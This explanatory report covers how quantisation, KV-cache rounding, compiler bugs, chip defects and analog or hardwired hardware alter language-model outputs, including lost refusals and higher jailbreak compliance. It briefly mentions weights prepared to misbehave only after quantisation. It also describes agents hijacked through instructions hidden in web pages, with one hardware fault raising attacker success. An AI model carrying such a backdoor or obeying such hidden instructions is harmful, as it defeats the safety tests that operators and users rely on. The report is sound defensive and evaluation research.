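Reversing the sign of every error reverses the sign of the sum, and doubling every error doubles the sum. If the errors are random, the sum averages out to zero over many draws, though it may not be zero in any single draw. Real rounding is like a single draw in that it produces one particular set of errors, and their sum may be positive, negative or close to zero. The number of bits roughly determines the size of the errors but gives little indication of whether the sum will be positive or negative.

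The evidence for this is good but not conclusive, because neither mirror result was statistically clear by itself and there were only six random draws. Llama's three shuffled builds averaged −4.8 points, almost half the real shift, so this model may have some general tendency to refuse more when its weights are disturbed.

Kaya's method also shows that the change came from the weights and that the 4-bit kernels had little to do with it. A build with weights W + E, stored and computed at 16 bits, shifted Llama by −10.7 points and Qwen2.5-3B by +4.8, close to the shifts in the real 4-bit builds. The weights also caused a stranger fault, in which the MXFP4 build of Qwen2.5-3B sometimes failed to stop and wrote an imaginary next message from the user. This happened in 10.5% of replies to harmless prompts, and still in 8.5% after Kaya converted the weights back to 16 bits.

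Other ways of rounding the same models gave different shifts:

| Build | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start (points) | Llama-3.2-3B, free start (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 8.50 | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| Plain 4-bit | 4.50 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | build failed | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | −1.2 | +2.5 |

Kaya compared Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format of the llama.cpp engine, with a 16-bit build on the same engine. Q4_K_M did not shift either model significantly, but a plain 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B with smaller groups, also at 5.00 bits per weight, shifted by +4.1 points.

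Standard quality checks would not have found these shifts either. Kaya measured the probability each build assigned to the original model's replies to harmless prompts, a common test of whether quantisation has damaged a model. MXFP4 did worst on this test in all three models, although it didn't shift Qwen2.5-3B. The Llama build with half the real error lowered the probability of a typical token by only about 0.5%, but its jailbreak compliance rate was already 5.8 points lower.

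### Good answers and lost refusals

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, studied how well quality scores stand in for safety tests on a larger set of builds, made up of 51 combinations of model and format. The six models had up to about 7 billion parameters each, and the formats were AWQ, GPTQ and seven levels of GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp. Kadadekar ran the same quality tests on every build, along with the same safety tests for refusal, truthfulness, bias and resistance to jailbreaks.

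In nine builds, quality stayed within two points of the original or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by at least ten points. A tenth build narrowly missed the quality limit. The most extreme case was a GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-1B, whose answers came 8.5 points closer to the reference answers while its refusal rate fell by 68 points. A company that ran safety tests only on builds with poor quality scores would have approved this one without testing it. The nine builds included seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds but none of the six Q4_K_M builds, which fits Kaya's finding for that format.

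For every pairing of a quality measure with a safety measure, the two also moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others. The wording of refusals was one of the better warning signs. Builds that refused less often also tended to stop opening their refusals with stock phrases.

No quantisation method has turned out safest for every model. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) selected 1,067 difficult questions from XSafety, an existing safety benchmark, and used them to test quantised versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. At 16 bits, 93.1% of Llama's replies were safe. The figure was 93.3% with QUIK, a 4-bit method, and 89.5% with AWQ. AWQ did better than QUIK on Mistral, where the share of safe replies fell from 84.8% at 16 bits to 83.1% with AWQ and 76.4% with QUIK. A later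 version of the study covered 66 quantised variants, including some from methods that train the model with the rounding in place, and again found no method that was consistently safest.

The damage was easier to see at two bits. Human graders judged 13.5% of replies from one 2-bit version of Llama unsafe, compared with 7.4% for the original. Another 6.3% of the 2-bit version's replies were gibberish or repetition.

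The study also shows that results depend heavily on the choice of test. As a check, it included a Llama model deliberately altered to stop refusing requests. On the difficult questions, this model's share of safe replies was about 30 percentage points lower than the original's. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, both models scored 73.9%.

*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) found similar unevenness within one model. It tested Qwen3-4B at 16 bits and in INT8, AWQ and plain INT4, with 300 prompts per test. Under INT4, the model went along with deceptive requests 53.7% of the time, up from 42.7%, and carried out plainly harmful ones 19.0% of the time, up from 14.7%. Under AWQ, the second figure fell instead, to 11.0%. The four versions scored within 1.6 points of one another on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness.

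These results are tentative because Agnihotri and colleagues ran each test once and gave no margins of error. The rise from 14.7% to 19.0% amounts to 13 prompts. The change for deception is larger, at 33 prompts. They also tested the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, which appeared to carry out 77.6% of harmful requests under INT4, up from 56.7%. But 42% of its replies were too repetitive to make sense, and its score on a programming test fell from 41.5% to 9.2%. Some of the apparent compliance may just reflect that the model was too damaged to produce a refusal.

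### Why the audits disagree

According to Kaya, two audits of the same model can reach opposite results because every build has its own rounding error. This seems to have happened with Llama-3.2-3B. Kadadekar found that the GPTQ version's refusal rate for harmful requests was 20.9 points lower than the original's, whereas Kaya's GPTQ build had a jailbreak compliance rate 5.2 points lower.

The difference in prompts could matter, though. Kadadekar used direct requests for harmful content, while Kaya's free start used requests disguised by a jailbreak. Kaya also tested the plain 4-bit build on direct requests. It complied with 4.4% of them, compared with 6.4% for the original, a small difference that may be chance. So the type of prompt probably doesn't fully explain the different results. The two GPTQ builds might also differ in their sample text or conversion software, and nobody has yet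 run both builds on both sets of prompts.

Some of the disagreement comes from the scoring. In Kadadekar's study, refusal rates for the same build differed by up to 65 percentage points depending on whether refusals were counted by their typical phrases or judged by a language model. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 answers and agreed with the first on about 90% of them, and all ten worrying builds remained worrying. That makes an error by one judge less likely, but two language models can make the same mistakes. Kaya's hand labels differed from the judge's on 10% to 22% of replies, depending on the model.

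Researchers have tried to avoid judges by examining a model's activations. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) checks whether concepts related to danger are active before the model writes its first word, and compares the results at 16, 8 and 4 bits. It's unclear how well such measures predict behaviour. Earlier research had linked refusal to a direction in a model's activations, but Kadadekar found that this direction barely moved in any quantised build, including those that had lost most of their refusals. Kaya found builds in which the model's activations shifted along this direction but its behaviour didn't change.

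Greedy decoding is another limitation, because most chat services use random sampling. Larsen, in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts through four models under 20 combinations of temperature (how much randomness the engine allows) and random seed. For 18% to 28% of the prompts, the same model refused under some combinations and complied under others. When Kaya sampled at random, two runs of the original Llama disagreed on 18.9% of forced-start prompts, and a 16-bit run and a 4-bit run disagreed on 19.4%, so almost all of this disagreement would have occurred without quantisation. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, varied precision and temperature together for this reason. Kaya lists their study among the audits that found little change at four bits, or more refusal in some models.

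The audits described so far mainly concern rounded weights, but an engine can also quantise the KV cache, which Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou describe as a default in production in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*. They studied 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while a standard measure of quality got only 3% worse, and the bit width at which refusals began to collapse differed by up to four bits between model families. *The Channel Geometry of Refusal* attributes such differences to how developers trained the models after their initial training, rather than to their architecture. Comparing weight files wouldn't reveal a change to the KV cache setting, since the weights stay the same.

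The weight audits described here used small, downloadable models with at most 8 billion parameters. The largest commercial models have far more parameters and much more safety training, so they might lose less when quantised. Kadadekar warns against applying the results to them without a new test. Kaya, Kadadekar, and Agnihotri and colleagues all recommend testing the safety of each quantised build directly, which applies to the largest models too. The section on testing discusses how many prompts this takes. Kaya also recommends using 8 bits where memory allows, since none of the 8-bit builds shifted significantly.

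### What developers disclose

For a model with public weights, the file shows the number format. Some developers also test the model in the format they release. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS to work with most of its weights in MXFP4 and ran its published evaluations that way. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, did the same with INT4 for Kimi K2 Thinking. In this method, called quantisation-aware training, the developer rounds the weights during the later part of training so that the model learns to work around the rounding errors. The tested and released builds are then the same, at least until somebody converts the weights again for another chip.

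Customers of a closed model receive only text and have to rely on the developer to say which number format the model uses. The same is true when a cloud company serves an open model, because the company can convert the weights before loading them. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many such companies, lets customers filter the companies by number format, but the companies report the format themselves.

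A useful disclosure would state the format of the weights, activations and KV cache both in the safety tests and in the service that customers use. That might not be enough. In Kaya's study, plain rounding and AWQ both stored Llama at 4.5 bits per weight, but their shifts differed by 11 points. Someone can also deliberately prepare weights that behave well at full precision and misbehave only after quantisation. An overseer would therefore need to know exactly which build the developer tested and whether customers are getting the same one, for example from a cryptographic fingerprint of the converted file.

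## Faults in compilers and chips

A compiler can produce instructions that don't carry out the model's code, and a damaged circuit can get the wrong product when it multiplies two numbers. In both cases there is a correct result, and engineers may not notice for weeks that the system isn't producing it. Rounding and quantisation are different because they can change a model's answers while every part of the system works as its designers intended.

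### Two faults on Claude's TPU servers

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. Anthropic runs its Claude models on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs. Two of the bugs arose in the software that runs Claude on TPUs.

The other was a routing error, unrelated to the lower layers, that sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers Anthropic had set up for very long inputs. It matters here mainly because it made the TPU faults harder to find.

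On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a misconfiguration to the TPU servers behind its own API, which other companies' programs use to send requests to Claude. A feature meant to speed up the servers then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. The answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code sometimes contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic identified the problem and reversed the change on 2 September. It did not name the feature or explain how the probabilities went wrong.

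The second TPU fault involved the step that chooses each token. Claude keeps tokens, starting with the most probable, until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, then picks one of them at random. If "market" has a probability of 0.5, "beach" 0.45 and "bank" 0.04, these three reach 0.99 and Claude discards the rest.

Finding the most probable tokens takes time because the vocabulary is large and Claude's calculations are spread over many chips. Top-k selection saves work by finding only the k highest values instead of sorting the whole list. Approximate top-k saves more by allowing errors near the bottom of the selection. One method divides the vocabulary into groups and keeps only the most probable token from each. This can drop a fairly likely token if a more likely one is in the same group, but it always keeps the most likely token overall.

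In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU code sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature zero (greedy decoding). Engineers added a workaround but did not find the cause until August 2025. Claude computed its probabilities in BF16, but the TPU's vector processor works in FP32. To save time, XLA, the compiler that turns model code into TPU instructions, converted some of the operations to FP32. As a result, operations that should have identified the same top token used slightly different numbers.

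As a simplified example of how a token can disappear this way, suppose the top token has a probability of 0.4000 in FP32. The nearest BF16 value is about 0.4004. If one operation gives the maximum as 0.4004 and another keeps only tokens whose FP32 probability is at least that high, the top token falls 0.0004 short and is dropped. The compiler was behaving as documented, since a setting that allows extra precision is on by default.

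Anthropic then rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a compiler bug that made approximate top-k return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same code worked correctly on a CPU.

| Fault | Model | Began (2025) | Ended (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconfiguration | Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 | 25 August | 28 August |
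| Misconfiguration | Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 2 September |
| Approximate top-k | Haiku 3.5 (confirmed) | 25 or 26 August | 4 September |
| Approximate top-k | Opus 3 (suspected) | 25 or 26 August | 12 September |
| Approximate top-k | Sonnet 4 (suspected) | 25 or 26 August | Rolled back, no date given |
| Routing error (not a lower-layer fault) | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | Fix began 4 September, finished 18 September |

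The postmortem gives two dates for the start of the top-k fault. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of notices on its status page, dates the fault from 26 August to 5 September. The notice of 9 September listed Sonnet 4 as affected. Anthropic later could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

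Anthropic normally checks a change with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, then tries it on a small group of servers. These steps did not isolate the TPU faults. Claude often recovers from a single bad token, so an answer can contain one and still earn full marks. The benchmarks were also noisy enough to hide a small decline. The top-k bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools.

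User reports were hard to interpret too. Complaints began in early August, before either TPU fault existed, so the first ones can only have been about the routing error or ordinary variation. They increased sharply on 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers made the routing error much more common. At its worst, on 31 August, that error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. By then users were seeing different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic's privacy controls also limited which conversations its engineers could read.

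Anthropic has since switched to exact top-k selection, moved some operations to FP32, and added a test for unexpected characters. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes software developer Mike Hearn, who criticised the company for relying on more evaluations and apparently having no unit tests, which check small pieces of code individually. His criticism is reasonable, because a unit test could directly compare approximate top-k with an exact sort. But that test could still have passed, since the bug depended on the surrounding code.

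Anthropic reported no figures on refusals or other safety behaviour during the incident. The faults damaged the quality of Claude's responses, but it is unknown whether they made Claude more likely to comply with harmful requests.

### OpenAI's search for a hardware fault

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex, its coding agent, in October 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports the Codex team's findings. Engineers ran evaluations on each type of hardware in use. They also built statistical models to test whether hardware, software version, time of day and other factors explained how many users came back each hour. The evaluations showed slight problems on some older hardware, and the data on returning users gave this some support. OpenAI removed that hardware from service.

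Tibo did not say which hardware was involved, how large the effect was or what caused it. Worn parts could explain it, but so could kernels written for an older chip. The investigation found several smaller software problems, including a loss of accuracy in long conversations that Codex had summarised repeatedly, but no single large fault behind the complaints.

One of the software bugs made Codex switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. It was in the code for constrained sampling, which limits the tokens a model may choose so that its output has the required form. A misconfigured TPU server had caused much the same symptom for Claude users, so it's impossible to tell from stray foreign words alone which layer is at fault.

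### Chips that miscalculate without warning

A compiler bug can affect every chip that runs the same instructions, whereas a manufacturing defect affects one chip. Silent data corruption means that hardware returns a wrong result without signalling an error. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from faults that don't affect the output, errors that the chip repairs, and errors that it detects but can't repair. Memory usually stores extra check bits, called an error-correcting code, so that errors can be repaired. Arithmetic circuits have less protection, because a reliable check often means doing the calculation twice.

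Tung and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, simulated a data-centre GPU with single wires stuck at 0 or 1. Of 600 million wrong values, about 51% were zeros, 48% were other ordinary numbers, and 1% were infinities or "not a number", the special values that software checks commonly look for. The share of zeros is partly due to the set-up, since the memory started out filled with zeros and some faults stopped the chip from writing to it, but a check for special values would still miss nearly all the errors.

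Google noticed silent data corruption in its data centres in 2016 or 2017. In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025), Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues estimated that about 1,000 chips per million in Google's fleet cause it, with a range of 318 to 1,857 across 11 computing platforms. These are lower bounds, because nobody has a complete test for such chips. Meta's fleet studies also found about one affected machine in 1,000, according to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026). In a summary of Meta's work, the machine-learning software company ZenML contrasts this with about one device in a million for errors caused by cosmic rays.

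At a defect rate of one chip in 1,000, a cluster of 16,000 accelerators would contain about 16 defective ones if nobody removed any. Google tests its machines before use, but on one widely used platform these tests found only 12% of the defective machines, and the rest turned up after they had started work. Known defective accelerators in Google's training jobs typically produced one wrong output per 1,100 hours of checking.

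*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions to silent corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3, and that Google expected an event every week or two while training Gemini. Newer data from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, show a similar rate. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours, or about one incident every eight days for a job on 10,000 GPUs. Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure, so Meta's count of interruptions probably misses most of the corruption.

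### Voltage, frequency and ageing

The clock in a 1.5-gigahertz chip ticks about every 0.667 nanoseconds. A signal must get through its circuit before the next tick, or the chip may store the wrong bit. Lowering the voltage saves power but makes transistors switch more slowly. Suppose the slowest signal takes 0.600 nanoseconds and the lower voltage adds 8%. The signal then takes 0.648 nanoseconds and still arrives in time. If a small defect in one chip adds another 5%, the signal takes 0.680 nanoseconds on that chip and arrives too late.

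Raising the clock frequency uses up the same margin by shortening the tick, while ageing does so by slowing the circuit. Voltage also dips briefly when many circuits switch together. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) lists aggressive voltage and frequency scaling as a cause of silent corruption, alongside ageing and hidden defects. Firmware controls voltage and frequency, so an update meant to save power could push a borderline chip into making errors. This is an inference from how circuits work, not a documented incident. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), another ByteDance study, compared faulty GPUs with healthy ones and found nothing unusual in the faulty GPUs' clock frequencies or thermal limits.

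The studies disagree about the role of ageing. Zheng and colleagues traced when corruption first appeared in GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Tests before deployment caught 25% of cases, another 25% appeared within two months, and 40% appeared after about a year. The manufacturer's analysis suggested that heavy use gradually changes the circuits' electrical resistance. Mitra and colleagues blame manufacturing defects, including some that worsen in use, and do not think end-of-life wear explains the early failures they see.

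The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. Google might class some of ByteDance's cases as early failures, since a year is early in the life of a chip designed to last for several. The ByteDance sample is also small, at 23 GPUs. Both studies imply that a chip that passes a test on installation may not work properly a year later.

### Training on a faulty chip

Most research on silent corruption injects artificial errors, but Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that a cloud company had withdrawn for miscalculating. They trained identical models on each faulty machine and on a healthy one, using a compiler that fixed the order of every operation, so any difference in the results came from the hardware.

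During training from scratch, the loss (the measure of error that training is meant to reduce) was almost identical on healthy and faulty machines, but the models' weights steadily diverged. One machine made no errors for 450 steps, and then its model diverged about as fast as the others. The corruption seems to have put training on a different path, after which the gap grew by itself.

A hardware fault that changes the course of training does not always make the model worse. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model to answer questions, most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the one trained on a healthy machine. Their answers differed from that model's no more than those of a model trained on the same data in a different order. But on one faulty machine the loss jumped near the end of training, and accuracy on a reading test fell to zero, compared with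 90.79% on the healthy machine. On other machines similar jumps came earlier, and the models recovered.

Agreement in training loss is weak evidence that two machines have produced the same model. Meta listed silent corruption among the problems it had to solve when it added AMD GPUs to a fleet that had used only Nvidia's. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that training losses on the two makers' chips now agree to within 0.3%. This suggests that models learn equally well on both, but it doesn't show whether the finished models would refuse the same requests.

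The damage also depends on where an error occurs. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, injected faults into small models and found lasting damage when the faults hit the part of attention that decides which earlier tokens are relevant. Protecting the vulnerable calculations slowed training by 1.65% to 6.76%. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, looked for suspicious changes to the weights and repeated the latest training step when they found one. This worked on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, but it would miss errors that leave no obvious mark in the weights.

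### Faults while a model is in use

A fault in a trained model can affect one token and, through it, the rest of that answer. If the fault corrupts a stored weight, it can affect every answer until the operator reloads the model. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (Rubey, Coalson and colleagues, 2026) examines corrupted weights in agents, which use a model to take a series of actions. For each test, the researchers chose one weight at random and flipped two of its bits, because common error-correcting memory can repair only a single flipped bit.

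The damage was often small. On a set of smart-home tasks, Qwen3.6-27B got 71.4% exactly right with a fault and 75.6% without. With a fault, it also produced 51% more text on average, mainly because some faults made it repeat one token until it reached a limit. Agents sometimes detected failed actions and retried them. The worrying cases were fluent, valid commands with the wrong content, such as an unjustified change to a transaction, because the error could not be detected from their form.

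In scenarios designed to tempt an agent into harmful actions, Qwen3.6-27B took such actions in 42.2% of runs with faults and 33.3% of runs without. The rate fell slightly for two other models. All the fault-free percentages are consistent with samples as small as 18 runs, so the increase could easily be due to chance. Rubey and colleagues themselves call for more rigorous statistics.

They also tested whether faults made agents easier to hijack with instructions hidden in a web page or message. Averaged over many random faults, the attackers' success rate barely changed. One particular fault raised it from 31% to 43%, while the agent did its ordinary work as well as before. The team picked that fault because it had already caused one hijacking, so the result is weak evidence of how common such faults are. But it does show that an average over many faults can hide a harmful one, as with rounding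 errors in weights.

### Tracing a fault to its source

Both TPU faults came from optimisations, one a feature meant to speed up the servers and the other a shortcut for finding likely tokens. The ByteDance GPUs were defective regardless of the software they ran, but the software affected when the defect showed. Zheng and colleagues found that four GPUs that failed at matrix multiplication gave correct results in BF16 and FP16 but errors in FP32, FP64 or both. A new kernel that used a different number format could therefore expose a defect that the old one never triggered. The problem with OpenAI's older hardware could have come from either an optimisation or defective hardware.

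In principle, running the same job on another chip can distinguish a compiler bug from a hardware defect. A compiler bug should reappear on any chip of the same type under the same conditions, while a defect should stay with one chip. But Zheng and colleagues describe how misleading the symptoms can be. In one case, a GPU miscounted some tokens, and the program crashed later at a correct line of code. In another, engineers restarted training ten times from the same saved weights. The loss jumped in only some runs, and at different points, which led them to suspect the hardware.

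ByteDance now finds faulty GPUs by replaying the training job that went wrong. Two groups of GPUs process identical data, and software compares compact fingerprints of their results. After finding the group with the mismatch, the software repeats the work in more detail to locate the faulty GPU. This requires the fixed order of operations discussed earlier, because ordinary rounding differences would otherwise hide the fault. The company has used the method in 40 incidents. Standard stress tests had missed more than 60% of its defective GPUs, since many fail only on particular operations and numbers.

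Close monitoring is slow and can make a fault disappear. Checking the result of every kernel added 684% to the running time, and heavy monitoring lowered the error rate on two of the faulty GPUs. Anthropic had the same difficulty with a compiler bug whose behaviour changed with the debugging tools. Lei and colleagues instead run lightweight checks during training and repeat only the suspicious calculations, using moments when a GPU would otherwise be idle. This added 0.86% overhead to training. They traced one fault to a single matrix unit, number 94 on its chip. The other circuits in the same part of the GPU gave correct results for the same inputs.

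An engineer still has to confirm that the chip is at fault. One of ByteDance's alarms came from a bug in its training software, which had written data to the wrong place in memory. Tests can also miss a faulty chip. A GPU with a real memory fault passed every offline test after a restart, went back into service, and was corrupting data again a month later.

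## Models designed for one chip or built into it

The models described so far can all be moved to another chip, though their answers may change slightly. Other models are harder to move because the developer may have chosen a design that runs fast on a certain type of chip, or trained the weights to suit a single physical device. A chipmaker can also build the weights into the circuit, which leaves no weight file on the machine to inspect or replace.

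### Designs that suit the available chips

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argued that some research ideas win because they suit the hardware and software of the day, not because they are better. Neural networks benefited from this kind of luck, since chips made for video games turned out to be good at matrix multiplication. Hooker worried that specialised chips make it increasingly expensive to try ideas that don't suit them. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies this concern to generative AI. If chipmakers optimise for the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, alternatives such as text diffusion may never get efficient hardware.

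*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies that researchers can influence hardware too, for example by writing software for new kinds of chip before they are widely available, which helps create a market for them. OpenAI's Jalapeño chip supports this, because the company designed it around its own models. But it also supports Hooker's point, because a chip designed around today's models gives its owner a reason to keep building similar models.

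Memory limits have already changed how models work. Attention runs in several parallel "heads", and in the original design each head has its own data in the KV cache. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so at 16 bits per number the cache would take about half a megabyte per token, or 4.2 gigabytes for a conversation of 8,000 tokens. Meta instead used grouped-query attention, in which four heads share one set of data, reducing the cache to about 1 gigabyte.

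Grouped-query attention is part of the model, so Llama would still share data between heads on a chip with unlimited memory. FlashAttention, another method designed around GPU memory, is only a kernel. It processes attention in blocks small enough for the GPU's fastest memory and gives the same result as the ordinary method, apart from rounding. An operator can therefore add it to a finished model or remove it.

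Little is known about how such design choices affect safety. The developers of grouped-query attention tested it on summarising, translation and answering questions, which provide little evidence about refusals. A proper test would compare two models trained in the same way but with different kinds of attention, which is expensive for large models. *The Channel Geometry of Refusal* presents evidence that training matters more than architecture, but only for quantisation of the KV cache. Still, this kind of attachment is the easiest for an overseer to deal with, because the design is visible in the model's code and safety tests on the finished model include its effects.

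The chip company Extropic has gone further by designing transformer-like models for its own Z1 chip (*Z1T*, 2026). The chip's basic element is a circuit that switches randomly between 0 and 1 with an adjustable probability. Each element has only 16 adjustable connections, so Extropic made the models sparse, with far fewer connections than an ordinary transformer. The company claims that the models use over 100 times less energy on the Z1 than on GPUs, but it presents the work as an investigation of how the chip could be used.

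To get usable numbers from random circuits, the system averages many readings. If an element is 1 with probability p, the average of n independent readings typically misses p by about

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For p = 0.7, the standard error is 0.046 with 100 readings and 0.0046 with 10,000. An operator who took fewer readings to save time would make the arithmetic less precise, much as a shorter number format does. Anyone who runs a safety test on such a chip should therefore record the number of readings used.

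### A circuit that depended on its own silicon

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a 1996 experiment in which a computer evolved a circuit by testing thousands of candidates on a real chip. The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), whose cells a user can rewire by loading a new configuration. Thompson used only a 10 by 10 corner of its 4,096 cells. A string of 1,800 bits determined what each of the 100 cells did and which neighbours it took input from.

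The circuit had to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock to time the waves, but Thompson provided none. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a million nanoseconds.

The computer started with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored the circuit by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The computer made the other 49 by combining and mutating strings, favouring those with higher scores. Testing one circuit took five seconds, so 5,000 generations took about two weeks.

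None of the first 50 circuits could do the task, and the best one gave a constant 5 volts. After 220 generations, the best circuit was mostly copying its input to its output. By generation 3,500 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100.

Thompson then fixed the outputs of cells at constant values, keeping each change only if the circuit still worked. He could do this to all but 32 of the 100 cells. Some of the 32 had no connected path to the circuit's output, yet the circuit worked less well when they were fixed. Fixing one of them severely impaired the circuit, although that cell's output was not connected to anything. Thompson suspected that the cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. Later attempts to simulate the circuit, or to rebuild it from separate components, failed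 to reproduce its behaviour.

The original experiment moved the circuit only to a different part of the same chip, where the best circuit's score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. A later test on a second chip of the same type found that the circuit performed worse, though popular accounts often say that it failed on any other chip.

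The circuit was also sensitive to temperature. It worked perfectly over the 10-degree range in which it had evolved, but made brief errors when a light bulb beside the chip warmed it to 43°C and when open laboratory windows on a cool evening cooled it to 23.5°C.

Checking the configuration file would not have revealed these problems, because the 1,800 bits were the same each time. Commercial AI chips are much less exposed to such problems because their designers use clocks and restrict how parts of a circuit interact, partly so that people can understand the result. Thompson's experiment shows what can happen without those restrictions when a search rewards measured performance on one device. As a remedy, he proposed scoring every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages.

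### Weights held in analog devices

A similar problem arises in analog in-memory computing, where the components that store the weights also do the multiplying. Each component has a conductance G, meaning how easily current flows through it. At a voltage V, the current is G × V, and the currents from components on the same wire add up:

I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + … + GₙVₙ

This is the sum of products that a kernel normally computes. The chip doesn't have to fetch weights from memory, which saves time and electricity. A negative weight needs two components, and the chip subtracts the current through one from the current through the other.

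But programming a component is imprecise. The weights 0.70, 0.12, −0.33 and 0.04 from the earlier example give 0.73 with the activations 1, 2, 1 and 3. One chip might store these weights as 0.72, 0.11, −0.32 and 0.05, and another as 0.69, 0.13, −0.35 and 0.03. The first would give 0.77 and the second 0.69. The stored values also drift over time, so even a single chip may not keep giving the same answer.

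Noise-aware training prepares a model for this by adding small random errors to its weights as it learns. This favours weights that work well on average over many sets of errors, much as Thompson wanted circuits that worked on ten chips. Joshi and colleagues at IBM tested the method in *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* (2020). They trained an image classifier in software and programmed its 361,722 weights into analog memory. Its accuracy on a standard set of small images stayed above 93.5% for a day, close to the software version's.

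A developer can also measure one chip's errors during training and correct for them. Suppose the desired value of the first weight is 0.70 and the chip stores that weight 0.02 too high. Training would set the weight to 0.68, which the chip would store as 0.70. A second chip that stores this weight 0.01 too low would store 0.67, which is further from 0.70 than the 0.69 it would have stored without the correction.

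Physical neural networks extend the approach to objects not built for arithmetic. In *Deep physical neural networks trained with backpropagation* (2022), Wright, Onodera and colleagues used a vibrating metal plate, a simple transistor circuit and laser light. They passed data through each object, then used a computer model of it to work out how to adjust the settings. Training therefore accounted for the object's imperfections, but it also made the settings specific to that object. Accuracy at recognising handwritten digits ranged from 87% for the plate to 97% for the light.

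The IBM result suggests that noise-aware training can largely preserve average accuracy when weights move from software to a device, but it doesn't show whether two devices would make the same mistakes. If a company ran a chat model on analog chips, each chip would in effect be a separate build with its own errors. Random errors as large as those from 4-bit rounding shifted Kaya's Llama builds in both directions. Analog chips with errors of that size might therefore need individual safety tests, although nobody seems to have measured this.

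Geoffrey Hinton considered the extreme case in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022). An ordinary model is "immortal" because the operator can load the same weights onto another chip if the first one breaks. Hinton suggested giving this up in return for cheap, imprecise hardware that learns to use its own peculiarities and consumes very little power. He called this mortal computation because whatever the system has learned is lost when the hardware fails. To pass that knowledge on, someone would have to train a second device to imitate the first one's answers.

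If a model were built into one chip, a thief couldn't steal it by copying a file, but the developer couldn't keep a backup to restore after a bad change or send an identical copy to an outside tester. A second device trained to imitate the first would be a new model, and it might reproduce the first one's ordinary answers well without learning all of its refusals.

### A language model in permanent circuits

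Taalas, a company founded in Toronto in 2023, builds a model's weights into the chip itself. Its first chip, HC1, came out in February 2026 and runs only Llama 3.1 8B. The weights are in mask ROM, which is read-only memory. The masks, or stencils, that a foundry uses to pattern the chip's layers determine its contents. AI Central's *Hardwired* reports that rewritable memory on the same chip holds the KV cache and any LoRA adapters, which are small tables of extra weights that adjust a model's behaviour. Users can also change how much text the model takes into account.

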